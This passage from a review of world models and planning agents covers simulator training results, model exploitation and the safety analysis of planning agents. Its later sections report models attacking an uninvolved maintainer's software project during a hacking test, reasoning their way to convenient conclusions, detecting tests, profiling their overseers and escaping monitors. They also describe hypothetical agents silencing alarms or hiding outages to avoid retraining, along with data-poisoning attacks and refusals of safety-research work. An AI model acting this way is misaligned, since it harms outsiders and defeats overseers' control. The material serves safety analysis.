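*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, focuses on predicting the results of an agent's actions. The team trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including command lines, search engines and phone apps. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100 for prediction accuracy, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Search results were the hardest to predict for every model tested.

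The team first used this model as a simulator in which other agents could practise, which is background planning. Practice in the plain simulator did not help with one set of office-software tasks, where the agent's success rate fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. The simulator lacked information about the software's hidden state, such as the contents of a database, so its responses were unreliable. The team then added that information, along with instructions to cause particular difficulties, such as a failed request or an incomplete answer. After practice in this version, the agent's success rate was 36.1%.

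For web research, the team had the simulator invent fictional worlds, so that the agent had to search rather than answer from memory. This training raised the agent's score on real searches from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 after practice with a live search engine. The team also had the simulator leave full answers out of its search results, which taught the agent to open pages and read them, a useful habit that real search does not require.

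In a second experiment, the team trained an agent's own language model to predict results. Although the training involved no tools and only one prediction at a time, the model's scores rose by 3 to 13 points on all seven agent benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The explicit predictions in its reasoning on those tasks were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

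One task was to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting the list's address. Before training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, tried variations on this and ran out of time. After training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the route, so it changed the list of accepted addresses and completed the task.

That is planning in the sense used here, since the model rejected one action and chose another because of a prediction. It is less clear how much of the overall gain comes from such cases. The team compared the model with an earlier version of itself, not with a copy that had received the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else, so better general reasoning may account for part of the improvement. The team also did not change the model's predictions to see whether its actions changed accordingly,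 as researchers did with the Sokoban network.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, come closer to separating these effects. They trained a small model, with 2 billion parameters, to write a short forecast before it acts. The forecast describes what will probably happen, lists some expected milestones and gives a probability q that the task will succeed. The training had three stages:

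1. The model learned from a very large collection of agents' records, into which the researchers had inserted summaries of what happened later.
2. It learned to write its forecasts in a fixed format.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for completing tasks, for naming milestones that actually occurred and for giving accurate probabilities.

The reward for accuracy is

I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecast of 0.8 earns 0.96 after a success and −0.64 after a failure. Overconfidence doesn't pay. If the model succeeds half the time in some kind of task, it earns 0.25 on average by forecasting 0.5 and only 0.09 by forecasting 0.9.

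The table shows four models' average scores on seven sets of search questions. All four had ordinary reinforcement learning in the last stage.

| First stage | Acts without writing a forecast | Writes a forecast first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Records with summaries of what happened later | 45.2 | 49.1 |

Teaching the format alone added less than a point. Zhang and colleagues call this the "format-capability gap", because the model writes plausible forecasts without doing much real prediction. Learning what happens later did not help either unless the model also wrote forecasts. Combining the two added 3 points, and the special rewards in the third stage brought the score to 50.6. The predictions therefore seem to help when the model makes a decision. The extra text probably isn't the main reason for the gain, since it did little for the model that had not learned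 to predict. In competition mathematics, the complete method gained only 1.5 points over ordinary training, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for much larger models.

### When an agent can trust its simulator

A simulator that is right most of the time can still do harm if the agent always follows it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, argue that trust should depend on the decision at hand. If two actions are almost equally good, a tiny error can reverse their order. If one is far better, even a large error may not matter. Their rule is to follow the simulator's proposal only if

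predicted gain − bound on the simulator's error − uncertainty in the estimate > 0

Suppose a simulator predicts that the hospital would save $400 a month by changing suppliers. Its past predictions about such changes have nearly always been within $250 of the truth, and this estimate could be off by another $50 because the agent ran only a few simulations. Subtracting both errors still leaves a saving of $100 a month, so the agent makes the change. If past predictions had missed by up to $450, the agent would keep its supplier and collect more evidence.

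To confirm an advantage half as large, the agent needs about four times as many observations. Looking further ahead also makes the test harder to pass. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point and the simulator's probabilities are off by at most one percentage point, the predicted total can be wrong by up to 0.1 points over 5 steps and about 12 points over 50 steps.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues tried the rule on three sets of tasks that require an agent to call the right software function with the right inputs. The simulator, Qwen-AgentWorld, proposed a change to the agent's first answer and predicted the consequences.

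| Agent | Success alone | Always follows the simulator | Follows it only under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 50.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 50.7% | 92.0% |

The averages combine very different results. For the Llama agent, always following the simulator helped a little on two of the three sets but cut success on the third from 69% to 23%. The simulator also proposed the new answers, so the gains don't come from foresight alone. The rule also needs a collection of similar past requests with known outcomes, and its guarantee applies only while new requests resemble them. A hospital could build such a collection for routine orders, but not for a shortage that happens once a decade.

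When an agent with a simulator fails, its developers want to know which of the two to improve. Zhu, Chen and colleagues prove that records of the agent's work may not be enough to tell, however many there are. If the stockroom agent follows its simulator's advice and runs out of gloves, the log does not show what the rejected supplier would have done. The simulator may have been wrong about that supplier, or the agent might have chosen badly even with perfect predictions. To find the cause, someone has to test the alternative, or run the agent with an accurate model as Qian and colleagues did. In small artificial environments, targeted tests raised the share of failures traced to the right cause from about 50%, no better than chance, to 100%.

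### Task success is not the same as less human involvement

These experiments mainly improved task success or the quality of answers. None of the studies reports how often a person had to rescue an agent, correct its work or approve an action, and METR's time horizon doesn't measure this either. More success should mean fewer rescues, but the connection can be weak. With WebDreamer, an agent completed 37 of 100 tasks on real websites, compared with 26 without it. Someone who relied on the agent would still have to check all 100, because the result doesn't show which 37 are right.

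Several of these methods could reduce that work if researchers used them differently. An agent with accurate forecasts could finish the tasks it expects to complete and hand over the rest. Zhang and colleagues used the forecasts to improve the model's choices, but did not test whether the model could signal when a person should step in. When a proposal fails the test in *Dual-Frontier*, the agent returns to its own first answer, and when the WebShop simulator predicts a bad purchase, the agent keeps shopping. In a hospital, an agent could call the pharmacist at either point instead.

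The experiments also leave the other two kinds of autonomy unchanged. The agents could already act without approval because they worked in test environments or on tasks chosen for the purpose, and their goals came from the benchmarks. To find out whether a simulator makes an agent more independent in practice, researchers would have to give people the same agent with and without the simulator and compare how often those people intervene. Anthropic has counted how often people intervene when using its coding agent, but it did not make that comparison.

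## How a planner turns prediction errors into unsafe choices

In several of these experiments, agents did worse when they searched more or looked further ahead. MuZero's median score fell slightly when Hamrick and colleagues let it run far more simulations per move, and WebDreamer worked best when it simulated a single step. This can happen because errors in a world model build up over a rollout, and because a planner that compares many rollouts tends to pick one that the model is wrong about. An agent can therefore make a bad choice even with a fairly accurate model.

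### Errors build up over a rollout

A world model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time will get every step of a 50-step rollout right only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), if its errors are independent. To get every step right in 90% of rollouts, it would need about 99.8% accuracy per step.

In practice, prediction errors are rarely independent. Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so one error can alter every later prediction. Wang and colleagues note that this is most likely once the rollout moves beyond the model's training data.

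Errors in the same direction also add up faster than random ones. If the stockroom agent's model underestimates insulin use by one vial every day, its forecast of the stock in six weeks is 42 vials too high. If the daily errors are random, with a typical size of one vial, they partly cancel out and the forecast is typically off by six or seven vials (√42 ≈ 6.5).

Prediction errors affect the agent's choice only if they change which plan scores best. An error that raises every plan's score by the same amount doesn't change the choice, but errors usually raise some scores more than others.

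### Search picks out the errors that make a plan look good

Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each plan's value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which will on average be about 2.5 points too high. With 1,000 plans, it will be about 3.2 points too high. The model's errors average zero over all the plans, but the planner picks the plan that the model overestimates most. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner picks plans that look good only because the world model is wrong about them.

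If the plans are equally good, the agent gets less than it predicted, but no other plan would have done better. The agent does worse than it could have if the model makes larger errors about worse plans, as it may when those plans are unfamiliar. Suppose the hospital's usual way of ordering is worth 10 points, and the model has so much data on it that it predicts this value exactly. Every untried plan is worth only 8 points, but the model's estimates for these plans have a standard deviation of 1.

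| Untried plans considered | Average error for the best-looking one | Chance that the agent picks an untried plan | Average true value of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 9.95 |
| 10 | +1.5 | 21% | 9.6 |
| 100 | +2.5 | 90% | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | +3.2 | almost 100% | 8.0 |

The world model is equally accurate in every row, so the extra search alone makes the choice worse.

More search doesn't always turn prediction errors into unsafe choices. If the plans differ in quality and the errors are about the same size for all of them, the best-looking plan is usually better than average, though by less than the model predicts. When the true values and the errors vary by the same amount, about half of the predicted advantage is real. Search becomes harmful mainly when it reaches plans for which the model's predictions are less reliable.

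### An agent that learned to put out fireballs

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. Their agent had to survive in a scenario from the computer game Doom, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs. Its score was the number of time steps it stayed alive, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The training had four stages:

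1. The researchers recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random.
2. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the agent would die.
3. A small policy with 1,088 parameters practised entirely inside this simulator. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of it and developed new ones from those that survived longest.
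4. The finished policy played the real game.

This is background planning, but the evolutionary algorithm compares many policies by their simulated scores, so it can select policies that score well because of prediction errors, just as a decision-time planner does.

In early experiments, the agent's policy found a way of moving that, in some games, kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. Even when a fireball began to form, the agent could move in a way that put it out. In an earlier version of *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to having superpowers. The real game doesn't have this flaw. The policy could easily find the simulator's flaw because it received the simulator's internal memory as an input, which the researchers compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the agent as optimizing against the quirks of a neural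 network.

As a remedy, Ha and Schmidhuber added noise to the simulator. Their model predicts a range of possible next states, and a temperature setting controls how randomly the simulator picks among them. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each policy in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
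| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policy scored almost perfectly in the simulator but did no better than random moves in the real game. At 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the policy scored well without using an exploit and had no reason to learn to dodge. Ha and Schmidhuber do not say whether the failure at 0.50 came from the same fault or from an exploit.

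Adding noise to the simulator helped in three ways. It brought back the fireballs, because the simulator no longer got stuck predicting that the monsters wouldn't shoot. It made tricks less reliable, since moves that put out a fireball in one simulated game might not work in the next. It also made the simulated fireballs less predictable than real ones, so the policy practiced on a harder game than the real one. With the noise set to 1.15, the policy scored higher in the real game than in the simulator and beat the best previously reported score of 820. At 1.30, the simulator was too difficult for the policy to learn as much, although its results varied less from game to game.

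Someone who saw only the simulated scores would have chosen a temperature of 0.10, the worst setting in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could find a better setting because testing a policy in Doom is harmless. A company training a robot to work near people would have to test policies much more carefully.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Noise makes the whole simulator less predictable, including its accurate parts. Other methods try to identify where the model is unreliable. An ensemble is a group of world models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions usually agree in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones, so a planner can treat disagreement as a warning.

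MOPO, a method from 2020 for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings, turns such warnings into a penalty:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × estimated error

λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent is. In the ordering example, suppose the hospital deducts 2 points, twice the typical error, from every untried plan. With 100 untried plans, the chance that the agent picks one of them falls from 90% to about 0.3%.

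But a fixed penalty becomes less effective as the planner considers more plans. With 100,000 untried plans, the chance of a wrong choice rises to about 96%, because at least one estimate will probably be too high by more than 4 points. The penalty also makes the agent miss real improvements. If the model correctly values an untried plan at 11 points, the penalty lowers its score to 9, and the agent chooses the usual plan instead.

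The agent also needs a good estimate of its model's prediction error. All the models in an ensemble may agree and be wrong, for example if none of their training data includes a delivery strike. Wang and colleagues report that COMBO, a later study of learning from fixed recordings, found settings in which unreliable uncertainty estimates made agents perform worse. Wang and colleagues also point out that estimates can be right on average but wrong for the plans an agent carries out, because the planner keeps choosing the plans with the best predicted outcomes.

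Caution has had mixed results with language-model agents too. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu and colleagues tested a pessimistic way of using a simulator's proposals with the Llama-3.1-8B model. Compared with the agent without the simulator, success rose from 65% to 94% on one set of tasks and from 56% to 91% on another, but fell from 69% to 42% on a third.

### Shorter rollouts and replanning

Another remedy is to keep rollouts short. MBPO, a method from 2019, starts many short rollouts from situations recorded in the real environment instead of simulating whole episodes. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step gets a five-step rollout right about 95% of the time. MACURA, later work mentioned by Wang and colleagues, challenges the assumption that a model is equally accurate everywhere. If accuracy varies, a rollout length that is safe in one situation may be too long in another.

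Short rollouts also leave out later dangers. If the stockroom agent simulates only five days, it can't predict a shortage in the third week. A value function can cover the later weeks, but its estimates are learned too, and search can exploit their errors.

Replanning after each step, as in model predictive control, limits how far errors build up. But each time it replans, the planner again favours actions whose outcomes the model wrongly predicts to be good, and if the first action can't be undone, the next observation comes too late to help. Replanning also doesn't help if the sensors miss the hazard or the agent has no time to react. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) warns that faulty predictions can be catastrophic in autonomous driving, where time is short. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) adds that small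 errors can still accumulate and make control fail when an agent repeatedly acts on generated futures.

### Realistic predictions may not help an agent

The Doom simulator reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls in detail but couldn't keep track of the number of monsters. Even so, the policy trained at a temperature of 1.15 did well. A model can therefore be useful even when it gets facts wrong that seem important.

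A world model can predict well on average and still lead an agent to make poor decisions. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lambert and colleagues deliberately altered a world model for balancing a pole on a moving cart. The altered model fitted the test data as well as the original, but the agent that planned with it balanced the pole much worse.

Video generators make this problem easy to overlook because their predictions can look convincing. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such generators help agents in simulated environments. An agent proposes several plans, the generator produces a video of each plan's predicted outcome, and the agent carries out the plan whose predicted outcome looks best before planning again. One task was to recognize an object partly hidden or visible only from an odd angle, and another was to move objects with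 a robot arm. The table shows success rates for some of the generators.

| World model | Recognizing objects | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 44.5% |
| SVD, as released | 57.7% | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1, as released | 58.3% | 44.0% |
| SVD, with further training on actions | 61.0% | 46.5% |
| Wan2.1, with further training on actions | 62.6% | – |
| Runway Gen4, as released | 64.8% | – |

Every generator helped with recognizing objects. Zhang and colleagues found that success depended less on how good the videos looked than on controllability, meaning how closely the view predicted for an action matched what the agent saw after taking it. Some generators produced plausible videos that didn't show the requested action. After further training on recorded actions and their results, the 1.5-billion-parameter SVD did better than the released version of the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1. But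 Runway Gen4, a commercial generator without this extra training, scored highest, so a strong general video model can still be useful.

The robot arm improved much less. The best result, 46.5%, was only about four more successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues think the generators poorly predict contact between objects and the arm's exact movement. A weaker robot policy improved far more with the same SVD model, from 24.0% to 44.7%, so the benefit also depends on how good the agent is without the model.

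When Zhang and colleagues raised the average number of simulated futures per episode from 3 to 11 in this benchmark's recognition task, success with SVD rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. This fits the ordering example, in which considering a handful of options does little harm and problems start at a hundred.

Later work has shown more clearly that a world model can produce realistic video without being as useful for control. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) argues that the *World-in-World* results cast doubt on the assumption that a higher score for video realism means a better simulator. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 world models using a score that combined 16 measures of video quality. The score correlated at 0.825 with people's judgments of the videos, but at only 0.360 with success when the models controlled a two-armed robot in simulation. The second figure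 is imprecise because it comes from only six models.

These six models succeeded between 1% and 35% of the time on two tasks, while an ordinary robot policy succeeded 77% and 66% of the time. Each model generated one future, and another network worked out the actions needed to produce it. Because the system did not compare several plans, the test shows how useful the predictions were, but not how much search would add.

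Shang and colleagues also used two world models to estimate how often various robot policies would succeed. Both models gave success rates that were too high, possibly because they had learned too much from successful recordings.

Better training can make such estimates more accurate. *ProWorld* (2026) presents a world model whose predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with real ones across 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation was only 0.33 for Ctrl-World, which had tracked the results well in *WorldArena*. Adding recordings of failures to the training data made *ProWorld*'s model less optimistic. For a policy with a real success rate of 20%, the fitted trend gives a predicted rate of about 34% without those recordings and 27% with them.

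### Wrong predictions and wrong objectives

A better world model helps only if a bad prediction caused the unsafe choice. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle that its internal state no longer includes. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may not have time to stop.

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot correctly predicts that one plan will take it within 5 centimetres of a patient on crutches. If its objective counts only travel time and collisions, that plan may still score best, because the objective leaves out the danger of frightening the patient or making them fall.

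Better cameras and memory could prevent the collision with the obstacle, but could also make near misses more common. If the robot's predictions of where people will be can be wrong by up to 50 centimetres, a planner that must avoid collisions has to keep at least that far away. If a better model reduces the error to 5 centimetres, the planner can save time by passing much closer.

An objective can also be wrong in less obvious ways. The hospital might limit the stockroom agent to an average of one day a year without insulin. A plan with a 90% chance of no shortage and a 10% chance of a ten-day shortage meets this limit exactly, although the hospital would probably never accept it. Improving the forecast would not make the agent reject that plan.

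An attacker can also corrupt an agent's objective. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which Ma and colleagues changed the rewards in an agent's training data but left the records of actions and their results intact. The agent could still learn correctly what its actions would do, but it adopted the behaviour the attacker wanted.

Running the planner with an accurate world model, as Qian and colleagues did, can also show whether an error comes from the model or the objective. If the delivery robot then goes around the hidden obstacle, the error was in its original model. If it still brushes past the patient, the objective needs to change.

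## What a safety analysis of a planning agent has to examine

A planner can fail because of a bad prediction, a bad objective, incomplete records, a command that ran late or an update that undid an earlier repair. Wang and colleagues divide a system built around a world model into six stages (data, state, dynamics, evaluation, action and feedback) so that an analyst can look for the stage where a failure began.

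A hypothetical example shows how to use them. A company runs an online shop on 200 servers, and a language-model agent maintains them by freeing disk space, installing updates and restarting programs. Before changing anything, the agent can test the change in a simulator, a world model trained on two years of the company's logs. The agent's objective is to keep the shop online at the lowest cost. One server's disk is nearly full and contains a folder that looks like leftover temporary files. Deleting the folder would free a lot of space, but the payroll program reads it on the last day of every month.

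### Six places to look for a fault

The logs in the agent's data cover 24 payroll runs, but nobody deleted the folder before any of them, so the simulator has no record of what deleting it would do. An analyst should count the records for each combination of action and situation, check how old the agent's readings are and find out who can edit the logs. Wang and colleagues describe an attack called BadDreamer, in which training on altered videos caused a world model to leave a visible rider out of its predictions. To get good evidence at this stage, the analyst could remove or alter some records, retrain the simulator and see whether the agent's choices change.

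The state is the agent's internal picture of the current situation. On Monday the agent might read a note warning that payroll uses a folder. But a long task produces more text than a language model can handle at once, so the agent regularly replaces its history with a summary, and by Friday the summary may no longer include the warning. Engineers can plant 50 such warnings and count how many the agent still has after a week. If 45 remain, the agent has kept 90%, but the loss could still be serious if the other five concern payroll. The engineers should then restore a lost warning and check whether the agent changes its plan, which would show that the loss had affected it.

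Dynamics covers the simulator's predictions, where an average can hide important errors. Suppose engineers test the simulator on 10,000 past changes, of which 100 affected payroll. If it correctly predicts 99% of the ordinary changes and 40% of the payroll ones, its overall accuracy is still 98.4%. The analyst therefore needs separate figures for each hazard. The analyst also needs to know how often changes that the simulator rates as 95% safe turn out to be safe, especially among those the agent chooses, because search tends to select plans that simulator errors make look good. Sorting errors by type also helps. Baraldi and colleagues did this for the faults they found in generated driving and robot scenes.

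In the evaluation stage, the agent scores and ranks its plans. The company's objective mentions the shop but not payroll, so the agent loses no points for a plan that stops salary payments. The planner might also treat a prediction as certain even though the simulator marked it as doubtful, which Wang and colleagues count as an evaluation error. To check for both problems, engineers can rank the same plans without seeing the agent's scores and use separate software to test each chosen plan against the company's rules.

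A good plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. If the agent schedules a restart for 2:00 but a queue delays the command until 2:40, the restart may interrupt a payroll run. Trials on spare servers should record which command ran, when it ran and how long recovery took. If restoring the folder takes three hours and the salaries must go out in two, a backup won't prevent the harm. Detecting a problem doesn't ensure timely recovery either. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a world model helped detect unexpected forces on a quadcopter, but the experiment did not show that the aircraft could have recovered in time.

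A safety analysis has to examine what the system learns from feedback. For example, the agent may propose deleting a payroll folder, but an engineer moves it to another disk instead and payroll runs normally. If the log pairs the agent's proposal with the good result, the next version of the simulator will learn that deleting the folder is safe. The log therefore has to record both the proposed action and the action actually taken. An update can also erase something the simulator had learned, so the engineers should rerun the old tests after every update, record which data went into each version and practise returning to the previous one.

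### Which errors matter

When one error leads to others, Wang and colleagues assign the failure to the earliest stage where something relevant to safety went wrong. If the logs contained no deletion before payroll, the simulator's wrong prediction and the agent's bad choice both result from a fault in the data. The company can use this rule to decide what to repair first, but only if it has records of what the agent observed, what it predicted, which plans it rejected and which commands ran. Wang and colleagues note that researchers studying real systems often lack such records, and so can't distinguish a faulty world model from a bad objective or a late command.

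Many prediction errors don't affect any decision. Wang and colleagues define a test for those that do, called decision-critical error:

DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M, z, A) ≠ G(M′, z, A), and 0 otherwise

Here M is a reference model, M′ is the model under test, z is the agent's state and A is the set of plans the agent is considering. G lists the facts that matter for safety, such as which plans the rules allow and which plan is safest. Suppose the company limits disk usage to 90%. If the simulator predicts that a cleanup will leave the disk 70% full and the reference model predicts 74%, the plan is within the limit either way and the error is 0. If the simulator predicts that payroll will run and the reference model predicts that it will stop, the error is 1.

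The test needs a reference model that the company has good reason to trust. The test also gives the same score to a trivial change of plan and a disastrous one, so Wang and colleagues require analysts to report the actual outcome along with the score.

They also distinguish four levels of evidence, which for the server agent might look like this:

| Level | What the company could report |
|---|---|
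| Model | The simulator predicts 98.4% of changes correctly |
| Planning | The agent's ranking of plans agrees with the engineers' ranking |
| Behaviour | The agent caused no outage in 500 trials on spare servers |
| Operational | Over six months of updates and faults, engineers caught problems and restored service in time |

A good result at one level doesn't establish a good result at the next. For example, a supplier that advertises only its simulator's accuracy hasn't shown how the agent uses the predictions.

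### The objective, the search and the permissions

Wang and colleagues place the objective inside the evaluation stage and treat human oversight as a condition at the system's boundary. A safety analysis of an agent with broad access to a company's computers has to examine both the objective and the oversight more closely.

An analyst should find out who set the objective, who can change it and whether the agent can influence it. The operations manager may have asked for a reliable shop, but if software scores the agent by the number of open alarms, the agent can improve its score by switching alarms off. Engineers can test for this with a server whose alarm is easy to silence and whose fault is hard to repair. The agent also reads requests from staff, and one such as "speed matters more than backups this week" could change what the agent pursues, even if the person who wrote it has no authority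 to set its goals.

A safety analysis has to check the horizon of the objective separately from the length of the rollouts. If the objective counts uptime long after the date the company plans to replace the agent, the agent has the same incentive to interfere as in the shutdown example, even if each simulation covers only an hour.

A safety analysis also has to examine the search budget, which is the number of plans the agent may try. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous but looks excellent because of an error in the simulator. An agent that tries 20 plans has about a 2% chance of coming across one, while an agent that tries 2,000 has about an 86% chance. Safety tests with the small budget would be weak evidence about an agent that runs with the large one. A larger budget can also make an agent more capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that raising the limit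 on how much computing an agent may use changes how difficult a task it can solve.

The company also needs a list of actions that it can't undo or that require a person's approval. Deleting customer records should always require approval, while restarting a program might not. But a list of single actions can miss a harmful combination. For example, the agent might reduce how long the company keeps backups from 30 days to one. Anyone can change that setting back, but an automatic cleanup that night would delete 29 days of backups. Approval therefore has to cover the predicted result of the whole plan, which the approving engineer needs to see.

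Finally, the design documents may describe only part of the agent's planning. They cover the simulator that the agent consults, but the agent's language model may also compare possible futures in its written reasoning or, like the Sokoban network, in its internal numbers. Engineers can disconnect the simulator and check whether the agent still prepares for events several steps away, but a learned habit can produce the same behavior. The kind of test that settled the question for the Sokoban network is still difficult in a large model, so switching off the simulator doesn't establish that the agent has stopped planning.

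### Foreseeing harm and avoiding it

An agent that can predict harm may still cause it. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. No harm resulted. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that such tests give models access to the open internet and disable some safety filters. According to The Record, the institute cautioned that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the incident to some degree.

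Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation without internet access, using another AI system to invent the responses. They interrupted the task just before the attack and edited the summary the model would continue from, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue its task and, separately, asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

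After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but the added information about the harm made no visible difference to how often it attacked. With all 16 additions, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, including Mythos 5.

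These results have at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different repair:

- The model predicts the harm while it works but gives it too little weight. Better predictions would not help.
- The model doesn't consider the harm unless somebody asks. In runs where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.
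- The model reaches a wrong but convenient conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that the date, 2026, showed that its surroundings were artificial.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour the third explanation for Mythos 5 and call it "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but their evidence is indirect. Anthropic found "biased reasoning" in separate incidents with its models. Such reasoning resembles what a planner does when it picks a plan because its world model is wrong about that plan, although nobody has shown that Mythos 5 consults a separate world model.

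The behaviour also appeared in 100 other simulated scenarios, where Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replay of the July incident, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. A low rate isn't always a sign of restraint. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason they gave in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, so they might attack more often where it is easier.

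The server company can run the same kind of test. Engineers set up a job in which the quickest solution, such as deleting the payroll folder, harms another department. They ask the agent what the deletion would do, and in a separate run they let it do the job.

| | Leaves the folder alone | Deletes the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the harm when asked | The result the company wants | The agent needs firmer limits, or has to check for harm before it acts |
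| Doesn't predict the harm | Luck, or an obstacle that may disappear | The agent needs better data or a better simulator |

Engineers can't distinguish the two columns by only asking the agent questions, or the two rows by only watching it. They should also count refusals separately, because an agent that refuses the whole job hasn't shown that it can do the job safely. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part.

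### Does the agent model its overseers and its tests?

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5 in the 100 scenarios, but they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from recognising the test rather than from better behaviour. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have attacked less if it had taken the responses it received for real. It stated in 89% of runs that they were fabricated.

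An agent can also learn about the people who run it. UK AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what an agent can access and learn. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, OpenClaw identified the institute and one of its own human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The server agent could learn such things from its work. It sees when engineers log in, and it may maintain the machines that store its activity logs and the data for its next training. If its world model includes these facts, it can predict which actions people will notice and which results will lead the company to retrain it. An agent that scores higher by avoiding retraining could then plan to keep a small outage out of the logs.

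Engineers can test whether the agent takes its overseers into account by changing one fact at a time. In some runs, they add a message that monitoring is off for the night, or that the results will be used for retraining, and keep everything else the same. If the agent's conduct changes, it has taken the overseers into account, but it may have recognised the test even if its conduct stays the same. Engineers should also measure how well the agent can tell the simulator from the real servers, because if it can, good conduct in the simulator is weaker evidence of how it will behave on the real servers.

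Reading the agent's reasoning helps, but it isn't enough. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. It is safer to keep the logs on machines the agent can't reach and to check what it did as well as what it wrote.

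### How rules treat planning

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, lists long-term planning among the capabilities that can contribute to large-scale risks. It lists a model's tendencies and its access to tools as separate sources of risk, which fits the lesson of the July incident. The code doesn't forbid planning or require developers to examine a world model separately, and it doesn't cover narrow planners that aren't general-purpose models.

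Developers' safety frameworks are also based on what a model can do rather than on whether it contains a planner. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for "instrumental reasoning", at which a model understands its situation and can avoid oversight well enough to undermine human control. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats long-range autonomy as an area for further research, without the full set of thresholds that it applies to areas such as hacking. This approach covers implicit planning, which a rule about a system's parts would miss.

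People may use a world model to train or approve another system, so the model's accuracy also matters for safety. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argue that regulators have to assess whether a simulated environment is accurate enough for its intended use, in addition to regulating what an AI system produces and what it may do. The brief gives the example of a world model that underestimates how easily a car skids in rain. A car trained in that model learns to drive too fast in the rain, and then passes a test that uses the same model.

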